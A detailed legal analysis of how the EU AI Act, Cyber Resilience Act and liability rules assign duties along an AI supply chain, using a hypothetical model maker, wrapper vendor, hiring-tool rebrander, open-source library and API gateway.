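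A company that doesn't store conversations has less to disclose, and a court can't penalise it for failing to produce records it never had. But without those records, the company will find it harder to disprove a user's account, and a court could decide the case on the user's screenshots. The maker of an app that gives advice about health or food therefore has a reason to keep some record of its tests, even if it deletes its customers' messages.

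The model company also isn't liable if the app's design caused the problem, for example because the system prompt instructed the model to leave out warnings. This defence is weak if the model gives the same dangerous answer without that instruction. A general warning that answers may be false can affect what users are entitled to expect, but it doesn't exclude liability. A model company that has to pay may still recover the money from its customer, and OpenAI's indemnity clause would support such a claim.

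### Objections from developers and industry

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, open-source developers feared that it would treat volunteers as businesses, so lawmakers exempted software that doesn't earn its maker money and created the role of steward. Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation, a large open-source organisation, later said "we are pleased with the outcome", according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

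Later objections are narrower. CPANSec, a security group for the archive of the programming language Perl, said that the draft guidance didn't fit its case. The volunteers who run the archive only host the code, and individual maintainers publish it. The Act exempts mere hosting from a distributor's duties, which answers much of this concern. But CPANSec thought the maintainers lacked an organisation to help them, and the exemption doesn't provide one.

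Fermigier asks who will pay maintainers. The Act requires manufacturers to send their fixes to maintainers, but it doesn't require them to pay maintainers. A maintainer may therefore receive many more reports, each with a proposed fix to review. Voluntary security certificates for open-source projects could reduce repeated checks by different manufacturers, but the scheme didn't exist as of September 2026.

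Manufacturers also have little time to prepare. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the standard to November 18, 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* lists October 30, 2027 as the expected date for further standards, six weeks before the main duties apply. Preparing from drafts will be much harder for a toolkit maker with five employees than for a large company.

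Technology companies have objected mostly to overlapping rules for cloud services. In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to exclude general-purpose cloud services not developed for a particular product. The Act's preamble already supports excluding them. But a manufacturer that runs its own server for its app can still fall under both the Act and NIS2, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the final guidance leaves this overlap unresolved.

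The Directive's presumptions could also be hard on a small app maker, which may have to disprove a defect in a model it can't inspect. But the injured user can inspect even less, and the app maker can choose its supplier, test the model's answers, buy insurance, and ask the model company for evidence before signing a contract.

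## When the EU AI Act treats a wrapper vendor as the provider

A recipe app falls under EU software law whether or not AI generates its recipes. The AI Act adds duties for products that use AI and places most of them on the "provider". A firm can be a provider without having trained a model. Its duties become much heavier if it sells its product for a sensitive use such as hiring.

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model. B builds a general office assistant on it and sells the assistant under its own name. C buys the assistant, rebrands it and sells it to employers for ranking job applicants. D publishes a free code library that B uses, and E sells B a gateway to A's model.

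### The roles of A, B, C, D and E

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, contains the current definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

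The other two roles concern sales. An importer is a person or firm in the EU that places a system on the market under the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. If B is American and a Dutch company brings the assistant to Europe under B's name, the Dutch company is the importer, and a Belgian shop that resells it is a distributor.

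B is a provider because its assistant is itself an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. The assistant does this by calling A's model, and the definition does not require B to have trained that model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, A is the provider of the model, and the firm that builds it into a system may be the provider of that system. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, says that a firm is a provider even if it only "encapsulates" existing AI software in its own product.

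| Party | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| B | Sells a general assistant | Provider of an AI system |
| C | Rebrands the assistant for ranking applicants | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| D | Publishes a free library | Supplier of a component |
| E | Sells a gateway | Supplier of a component |
| Employer | Uses C's tool to hire | Deployer |

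D's library only formats requests and infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system. If D published a complete assistant under an open-source licence, the Act would still mostly not apply to it, unless the assistant was high-risk or fell under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

E doesn't fit the definition of a distributor well, because a distributor supplies AI systems, while E passes on access to a model. But a gateway with its own chat page, such as OpenRouter, looks like the provider of that page, just as B is the provider of its assistant.

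### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

Some high-risk systems are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety-related parts of them. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring or hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a hiring use.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online text of the amended article, sets out three ways in which another firm can become the provider of a high-risk system:

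- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

C becomes a provider by changing the assistant's purpose, even if it changes none of the code. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. B describes an assistant that drafts letters and summarises meetings, but C advertises it in a brochure as a tool that ranks applicants. Putting its brand on the assistant would not be enough to make C a provider, because the rule on names covers only systems that are already high-risk.

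Article 25(1) also applies to deployers, so an employer could end up in the same position without C. If a company buys B's assistant for office work and then has it rank job applicants, it has probably changed the assistant's purpose. The company would then have a provider's duties, even though it uses the tool only in its own personnel department.

Article 6 exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. C cannot use this exemption because it never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their experience and likely performance is profiling. Even for tools that don't profile people, the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

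A modification is substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The modification must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or change its purpose. If an employer retrains C's tool on records of its past hires, and C hasn't planned for this, the employer may become the provider of the retrained version.

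C can avoid some of these surprises. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, notes that a provider's technical documentation describes planned changes to the system. C should include a change of model among them, because A will eventually retire the version C tested, and an unplanned replacement could require a new assessment.

Of the three routes in Article 25(1), only the rule on names provides for firms to allocate the provider's duties by contract. If B's assistant were already high-risk and C merely rebranded it, the two could agree that B would keep those duties. A firm that changes a system's purpose does not have this option.

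### What C has to do

Article 16 lists the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. Before selling the ranking tool, C must assess and reduce its risks, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that it keeps records automatically and a person can oversee it. C must also test the tool's accuracy and security and set up a quality management system.

C then carries out the conformity assessment, which it can do itself for hiring tools. It signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Once the tool is on sale, C must monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents.

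Some of this is difficult for a firm that didn't train the model. C must state in its instructions how accurate the tool is and by what measure, but the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out. There is no single correct ranking of applications to compare the tool's output with. C could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but recruiters have biases too.

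It is also unclear how the Act's data rules apply to C. A high-risk system developed by training a model needs training data that meets quality standards. If the developer uses no training techniques, the standards cover only the test data. C could argue that it trained nothing, but its tool depends on a model that A trained on data C can't inspect. Under either reading, C can test whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently.

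The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, write their technical documentation on a simplified form. They still have to meet the same requirements for the tool.

The employer must also follow C's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A public body must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission has drafted a template for that assessment and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

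### What B owes C, and how B can avoid it

Once C is the provider of the ranking tool, B no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. Under Article 25(2), B must cooperate closely with C and give it the information, technical access and other help C needs to comply.

The original Act already contained that general duty. The July 2026 amendment spells out what it includes, where relevant:

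- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The same amendment made a breach punishable by a fine.

B might give C its test results, a list of the kinds of documents the assistant tends to misread, and a test account in which C can run thousands of invented applications. The Act protects trade secrets, so B could show C's testers the system prompt under a confidentiality agreement instead of handing over a copy. B can't supply information it doesn't have, such as A's training data.

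Article 25(2) does not apply if B has clearly specified that its assistant is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Read literally, this exception also removes the sentence that ends B's role as provider of C's version. That is probably not the intention, because the exception goes on to mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents.

B may still fall under the high-risk rules even if its terms of service exclude high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms doesn't help if the provider's advertising or examples promote those uses.

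| How B presents the assistant | Status of B's assistant under the draft | How C becomes a provider | Must B help C under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out high-risk uses in all its materials | Not high-risk | By changing the purpose | No |
| Sells it only for customer service, but doesn't rule out changes | Not high-risk | By changing the purpose | Yes |
| Sells it for any task, or excludes hiring in the terms but shows CV ranking in an advertisement | High-risk | By putting its name on it, unless a contract provides otherwise | Yes |

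If B wants to sell a general assistant without meeting the high-risk requirements, it should repeat the exclusion in its instructions, sales material and contracts. Its sales staff also shouldn't offer the assistant to recruitment agencies.

The exception is fair to a vendor that never wanted recruiters as customers, but the exclusion is easy to write and most vendors will probably adopt it. Firms like C will therefore often get no help under Article 25(2), though C might still be entitled to a written agreement with its suppliers under Article 25(4). C would also be selling a use that B has ruled out, which B could treat as a breach of contract and a reason to end C's access.

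The draft was open for comment until July 23, 2026. Such guidelines aren't binding. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission also announced separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, to be developed in 2026. In the May draft, the Commission said it was still preparing them and promised more detailed examples of all three routes in Article 25(1).

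### When fine-tuning makes a firm the provider of a model

B is the provider of a system, while A is the provider of the model inside it. B could also become a model provider if it changed the model enough. Common ways of building a wrapper, such as writing a system prompt or connecting the model to a database, are far from enough because they don't train the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, might be enough.

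The European Commission considers a firm the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

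If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. These figures come from the levels at which the Commission presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities (10^25) or is a general-purpose model (10^23).

For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training text. If B fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, this takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations. The table compares this figure with each threshold. The first row assumes that A trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

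| What B knows about A's model | Threshold in operations | Fine-tuning text needed to reach it | Compared with B's 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original compute, 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens | 50,000 times as much |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion tokens | 79,000 times as much |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion tokens | 790 times as much |

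B is far below all three thresholds. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects firms that modify models to become providers only in exceptional cases. If B fine-tunes through A's API, it may not count as having modified the model, because the Commission considers who controls the model's weights (its parameters).

A substitute threshold can be far lower than the one it replaces. Training the model in the first row took fewer than 10^25 operations, so it probably wouldn't count as a systemic-risk model. If A kept its training compute secret and B couldn't estimate it, B's threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, about 63 times lower. A firm that plans heavy fine-tuning therefore has good reason to ask A how much compute it used.

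A firm that crosses the threshold has limited duties if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks.

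Compute is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards, may need no training at all. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by the academics Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg to treat system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications but jailbreaking as a substantial one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, proposes judging a modified model by how its behaviour has changed.

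Either approach would better identify wrappers that remove safeguards, but small firms would find it harder to apply than a formula. The Commission calls its one-third figure indicative, so it could still act against a dangerous modification below the threshold. Its FAQ gives firms little warning of this.

### A model that its maker keeps out of the EU

B can also become the provider of A's model without changing it. If A first supplies the model to B in the EU, A is its provider. Suppose instead that both companies are American, and B buys access in the United States, builds its assistant there and launches it in France. The European Commission considers that A's model enters the EU market with the assistant. A is normally still the model's provider, even if A has never sold anything in Europe.

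As an exception, B counts as the model's provider if A has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in systems meant for the EU. It is uncertain whether a list of supported countries that merely omits the EU would be clear enough.

This is much worse for B than crossing the fine-tuning threshold, because B's duties would cover the whole model rather than only its own changes. B would have to document a model it didn't train and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. A firm with only API access can't do this properly, so it would have to use a different model in Europe. The rule is harsh, but without it a model could reach European users with nobody responsible for it under the Act. B can protect itself by reading A's terms before the launch.

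### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

B has transparency duties even if nobody uses its assistant for hiring. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers have separate duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

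These rules apply to systems rather than models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* points out that they therefore cover app makers that use somebody else's model. B must make sure the assistant identifies itself as AI, and B can't leave this to A.

A can do more of the marking. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a system's provider may rely on marks that the model company adds, but the provider must still show that it complies and make sure that people who see the content have a way to detect the marks. B should therefore check the finished output rather than accept A's assurance. If E's gateway removes the mark while converting an image to another format, B's product fails to comply even though A marked the image correctly.

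C's duties depend on how its tool works. A tool that only gives the employer a ranked list doesn't interact with applicants. If C adds a chatbot that interviews them, the chatbot has to make clear that it is an AI. C would also have to be careful about assessing an applicant's enthusiasm from a recorded voice or face, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and the ban probably extends to job interviews.

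The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that formal adoption would follow once translations were ready. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes that the guidelines are non-binding. App makers still had to comply with Article 50 from the start date, so they had very little time to adjust their products to the Commission's interpretation.

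### The ban on intimate images made without consent

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A similar ban covers child sexual abuse material. The most obvious targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude.

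The ban also covers some products that have an innocent purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, selling a system that wasn't made to produce such material is still illegal if both of these conditions are met:

- The system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such material and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

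Suppose B adds a photo editor to its assistant, using an image model from A. B didn't intend the editor to be used to undress people in photos, but it can foresee that some users will try. If they can repeatedly succeed by rewording a request, the result is reproducible. Rewording is probably not a significant technical modification, so B can't dismiss these users as hackers.

The law doesn't define "reasonable and adequate", and no safeguard works every time. B can rely on A's filters for much of the prevention, provided it keeps them on and tests them with photos of people who have agreed to take part. It should also try publicly known ways to bypass the filters before launch and whenever the model changes. A photo doesn't show whether the person in it has consented, so the safest course is to block all such edits of real people.

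A's filters alone don't meet the part of the test about correcting misuse. A victim who finds a fake image is likely to complain to B, whose name is on the product. B therefore needs a way to receive complaints, find the account responsible and fix the weakness that allowed the image. B would have a weak defence if it received several reports of the same workaround and left it working.

E could also undermine B's safeguards. If A's service is down and E's gateway sends requests to a backup model with weaker filters, the editor may start producing images it previously blocked. B should limit E to models that B has tested. If a wrapper runs a downloadable image model without filters, it has no upstream protection, and its vendor must build the safeguards.

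The ban on intimate images doesn't cover edits to an existing picture that neither expose more of an intimate part nor change the nature of a sexual act, so correcting the colours of a nude photograph is allowed.

The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system to make such material, and a person acting privately is not a deployer under the Act. Criminal law may punish someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, but this ban doesn't apply to them, which makes the vendor's safeguards more important.

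### Dates and supervision

The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, and those for regulated products in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the first set to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model providers, with two more years for models already on the market |
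| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on intimate images, and the duty to mark output for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |

Articles 16 and 25 take effect at the same time as the high-risk rules. C can therefore sell its ranking tool without a conformity assessment until December 2027, and B doesn't yet have to give C anything under Article 25(2). Discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the tool.

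The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the model. National authorities normally supervise a product like B's, which runs on another company's model. If A sells an assistant that competes with B's, two very similar products will have different supervisors.

C may be able to avoid the high-risk rules for longer by launching before they start to apply. The rules cover a system launched before that date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. But when A retires the model behind C's tool, C will have to switch to another, and replacing the part that does the ranking could well count as a significant change.

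## What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers of tools and components

C has turned B's office assistant into a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants, so it must document facts that only its suppliers know, such as how A tested the underlying model for bias. The assistant also relies on D's free code library and E's gateway. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires C and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the suppliers will give.

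Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined C's situation with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They designed a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and shortlist them, and listed the questions its provider would have to answer under the Act. They concluded that the provider would struggle to get the necessary technical information from the model company, both before and after launch. Because the system is only a design, the study identifies likely gaps but doesn't test how a model company responds to a real request.

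The gaps also affect applicants. Under Article 86, an applicant harmed by a decision based on C's tool can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in it. The employer must rely on C for much of that explanation, and C must rely on A and B.

### What the agreement must specify

Article 25(4) applies to the provider of a high-risk system and to any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. They must specify "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that will let the provider comply fully with the Act. The help must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, so C can't demand a test that nobody yet knows how to perform. This rule, like the others for hiring tools, applies from December 2027.

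The Act doesn't list the documents a supplier must hand over. Schnurr argues that the parties may choose the form of the help but may not waive it, and that each request must relate to a specific duty of the provider. If C sells its tool in Poland, C could ask how well A's model processes Polish CVs, but A could refuse a request for all its research on languages. Schnurr would also allow more probing questions about inputs that strongly affect the system's risks, so C could ask more of A than of D.

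Suppliers' trade secrets have less explicit protection under Article 25(4) than elsewhere in Article 25. In the consolidated text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the clause on confidential information mentions paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4. A supplier can still rely on general trade secrets law and on the Act's preamble, which says that the help suppliers give should not compromise trade secrets. A confidentiality clause in the agreement would avoid a dispute over whether the supplier's trade secrets are protected.

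The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus, added the words "AI model" to the original Act's list of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. None of the amendment's 47 introductory paragraphs explains the addition. It probably confirms what the Act already meant, because the open-source exemption had always excluded general-purpose models, and that exclusion would have been pointless if Article 25(4) didn't cover them. But A can no longer argue that a model is not a component.

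### Who can use the open-source exemption

Article 25(4) doesn't apply to third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. If D is a volunteer who publishes a library and earns nothing from it, D doesn't need an agreement with C. C remains responsible for the whole tool, but C or B can at least read D's code and test it.

The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so A couldn't avoid the duty by releasing its model under an open licence. Article 53 requires model companies to give documentation to firms that build on their models, but excuses most open-source models from that duty unless they pose systemic risk. The maker of an ordinary open-source model may therefore have no duty to provide documentation under Article 53, but still have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4) with any hiring-tool company that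 downloads the model. The maker usually doesn't know who those companies are. It could publish a standard agreement alongside the model, but it is uncertain whether an authority would accept that.

A small open-source model that only extracts dates from CVs is probably exempt. The exemption excludes general-purpose models, and that exclusion would serve little purpose if the exemption covered no models at all. However, the July amendment lists "AI model" separately from "components", and the exemption mentions only components, so a strict reader could conclude that no model is exempt.

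**A free library with paid hosting.** If D gives the library away but also charges firms to run it on D's servers, the hosting is an ordinary paid service, and a provider of a high-risk system that uses it needs an agreement with D. The free copy is harder to classify because the exception in Article 25(4) depends only on the licence. Under the Act's preamble, the open-source exceptions should not cover components whose makers earn money from them, including through technical support or a software platform, except in transactions between microenterprises.

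Under the preamble, D could owe an agreement to a firm that downloads the free copy and never pays. D could reply that the preamble isn't binding and can't add a condition that isn't in the article. A company that offers both a free library and a paid edition, as the company behind LiteLLM does, would be unwise to rely on that argument. It could publish one set of compliance documents for both editions at little extra cost.

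Suppose C's hiring tool looks up applicants' former employers with a free public search engine. Being free of charge doesn't make a service open source, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, because the search engine is a service that C's high-risk system uses. But the tool may choose a website only while it is running, and the website's owner may never learn that a hiring tool has called it.

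Schnurr considers this an open question and thinks a written agreement is infeasible for such connections. C could more simply limit the tool to a few services that will sign an agreement. A hiring tool has little need to search the open web, and results about a stranger with the same name could harm an applicant.

### What C needs, and who has it

Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share for each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The table applies those proposals to C's tool.

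| C's duty | What C needs from others | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known risks, measures against them and the extent of testing | A for the model, B for the assistant |
| Data quality (Article 10) | The kinds of training data, known gaps and results of bias tests | A |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Test results, how they vary between groups and languages, and what makes them worse | A and B; E knows which model answered |
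| Security (Article 15) | Weaknesses, safeguards and fixes | A, B and E for their own services; D's fixes are public |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Records of requests, model versions and routes | B for the assistant, E for the route, A for the model |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Notice of changes and newly discovered risks | All four |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Quick help in finding the cause, and news of similar incidents elsewhere | All four |

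C can measure the finished tool's accuracy without its suppliers' help by running invented applications through it, but the suppliers' results would help C find out why the tool fails. Logs are harder to replace, because C can't recreate a record that nobody kept. The Act requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A firm that reaches a model through an API normally can't see the logs on the model company's servers, and those logs may not exist if B has arranged for A and E to keep no data.

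Suppose C's tool starts to rank older applicants lower. A may have updated the model. B may have edited the system prompt to favour recent skills, or installed a new release of D's library that cuts off long CVs. E may have switched to a backup model while A's service was down. C sees only the changed rankings, and each of the other firms can rule out only its own part in the change.

If the change amounts to unlawful age discrimination, C may have a serious incident to report, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Article 73 requires C to investigate and to cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't require A, B, D or E to help. Schnurr points out that any such duty has to come from Article 25(4), so C should settle it in the contract before an incident occurs. The contract could name a contact at B and set a deadline for the first reply.

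Suppliers need to announce changes without being asked, because C can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. C has to raise any questions about a particular group of applicants, because only C and the employer know that something looks wrong. C should also report problems to its suppliers, since the same fault may affect their other customers.

### Direct agreements or a chain of contracts

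The wording of Article 25(4) suggests that C would need a direct agreement with each supplier whose work goes into the tool, in this case A, B and E. But C bought only B's assistant and may not know that D and E exist. E may not know that its gateway carries job applications.

Schnurr therefore proposes that each firm request information from the supplier it already has a contract with, so C would ask B, B would ask E, and E would ask A. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it describes inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system, and C did not incorporate E's gateway.

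A chain of agreements also reduces paperwork. If 100 companies each turned B's assistant into a high-risk product, they would need 300 agreements to deal directly with A, B and E. With a chain, each company would sign only with B, B would sign with E, and E would sign with A, for a total of 102 agreements. A would answer questions from one customer instead of from 100 companies it doesn't know.

Schnurr adds two limits to suppliers' duties. A supplier would owe help under Article 25(4) only if it had a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system about that system. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses, for example in its terms of service. The exclusion wouldn't protect a supplier with such a contract if its marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted the high-risk use.

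These limits are meant to keep rules for hiring and medicine from spreading to every digital service. Schnurr worries that suppliers facing vague or excessive requests will refuse to serve high-risk providers, which would deprive hospitals and others of useful products.

They would also suit large suppliers. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published the proposal, has both companies and regulators as members. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series, and Microsoft sells both access to models and assistants built on them. CERRE says the companies bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. The practical problem exists whoever paid for the work, because C can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about.

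The two limits are harder to defend. Lawmakers rewrote paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 25 in the same amendment. They kept a right to rule out high-risk uses in paragraph 2, which covers the original provider of a system that somebody else makes high-risk, but put no such right in paragraph 4. Schnurr acknowledges the difference, and a court would probably conclude that it was deliberate.

The chain also has a gap above B. If B has presented its assistant carefully, the assistant isn't itself high-risk, so Article 25(4) doesn't oblige E to help B, or A to help E. Schnurr accepts that the article largely doesn't cover these links, which are left to the firms' own contracts. A small company like B has little power to add terms to a model company's standard contract. B could promise C a bias report and then find that A won't supply one.

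Requiring a contract about the particular system could exclude even direct customers. Most developers open an account with a model company by accepting general terms that don't mention a hiring tool or any other product. If C bought access from A that way, A could argue that the contract wasn't about C's system. If A advertised its model to recruiters but sold it only through E, A would have no direct contract with C, so the exception for a supplier's conduct wouldn't apply.

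Model companies could also rule out the use of their models in hiring as easily as B can under Article 25(2), and C would then get no help from them either. Schnurr expects providers to favour suppliers that support their compliance, which gives suppliers a reason to offer that support. This incentive may work for a bank choosing between several model companies, but it won't help much when B has already chosen the model. Schnurr also concedes that unequal bargaining power can defeat these arrangements and that cooperation may fail after a serious incident.

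A better arrangement would pass routine information along the chain but let C go directly to any supplier it can identify, especially A, whose model does most of the ranking. Each firm should also have to name its own suppliers and impose the same duties on them. The GDPR already works roughly this way for personal data. C could ask B for such a clause now, through which it would at least learn that E exists.

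Some information, such as an unfixed weakness in A's model, is too sensitive to pass along a chain. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead. Article 25(4) gives no clear basis for showing it to a regulator instead of C, but model companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have accepted a limited form of disclosure to regulators. Under the code's transparency chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, a national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain parts of a model's documentation when it checks a high-risk system built by another firm. The request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary.

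This helps an inspector examining C's tool, but it doesn't help C, which needs the facts before it puts the tool on sale. C may learn more from the documentation that A has to prepare for firms building on A's model. Schnurr calls the code's template for this documentation a natural starting point, but the template covers models in general and may contain little about hiring.

### Fines for failing to make an agreement

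The original Act set no specific EU fine for breaching Article 25(4). The July amendment added one, which appears in the consolidated Article 99 reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized firms and to the slightly larger ones the Act calls small mid-caps. If A had a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum would be €600 million. If C were a small firm with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum would be €120,000.

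The fine applies to breaches of the duties of "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A is the provider of a model, and B is the provider of an AI system. E is none of these if it only runs a gateway, nor is a company that sells C a paid code library.

C could therefore be fined for having no agreement with E, even though E could refuse to sign one without risking a fine. An authority might argue that lawmakers must have meant "operators" to include suppliers, since providers are already operators and the extra word would otherwise add little. E's reply, that the Act defines the term and that a penalty needs clear wording, is probably stronger.

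National law can fill only part of this gap. Member states must set penalties for operators that breach the Act, which can include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. But this duty also refers to operators, so it doesn't require a country to punish E. C can sue under ordinary contract law if E signs an agreement and then breaks it, but may have no claim if E never signs.

Authorities must consider a firm's degree of responsibility, its negligence and its cooperation when they set a fine. C should therefore ask its suppliers for written agreements and keep a record of any refusals. A refusal doesn't excuse C from meeting the requirements for the tool, but it would be good evidence that C had tried. If a supplier refuses to provide essential information, C will have to find another supplier.

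### Guidelines and model clauses

The amended Act requires guidelines on Article 25, which the European Commission is preparing. They could settle whether C must look beyond B and whether a supplier may rule out high-risk uses. Until they appear, firms have little to work with beyond the text of the Act and proposals like Schnurr's.

The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and must publish any such terms free of charge. In June 2026 Schnurr was still discussing what they might contain. The July amendment added AI models to the duty itself but not to the list of inputs these terms may cover. The AI Office could still treat a model as a component, and terms that left out the model company would help C little.

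Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. That standard covers quality management, so C and A still have no official standard for measuring accuracy that they could cite in a contract.

Lawyers have already drafted a clause for Article 25(4). SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) makes each party to a sale promise that it has written agreements with its own suppliers. In those agreements, the supplier acknowledges that its service is for an AI product the Act regulates, and promises to give its customer all the information, access and help the customer reasonably needs to comply. The supplier keeps its intellectual property.

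The acknowledgement is the most useful part, because a supplier that signs it can't later say it didn't know about the hiring tool. The promise of help is too general to settle a dispute over, for example, whether A must share a bias test. The clause also doesn't require suppliers to get the same promises from their own suppliers, so B might sign it for C without having any promise from E. C could add a list of test results, a notice period for model changes and a requirement that B get the same promises from E.

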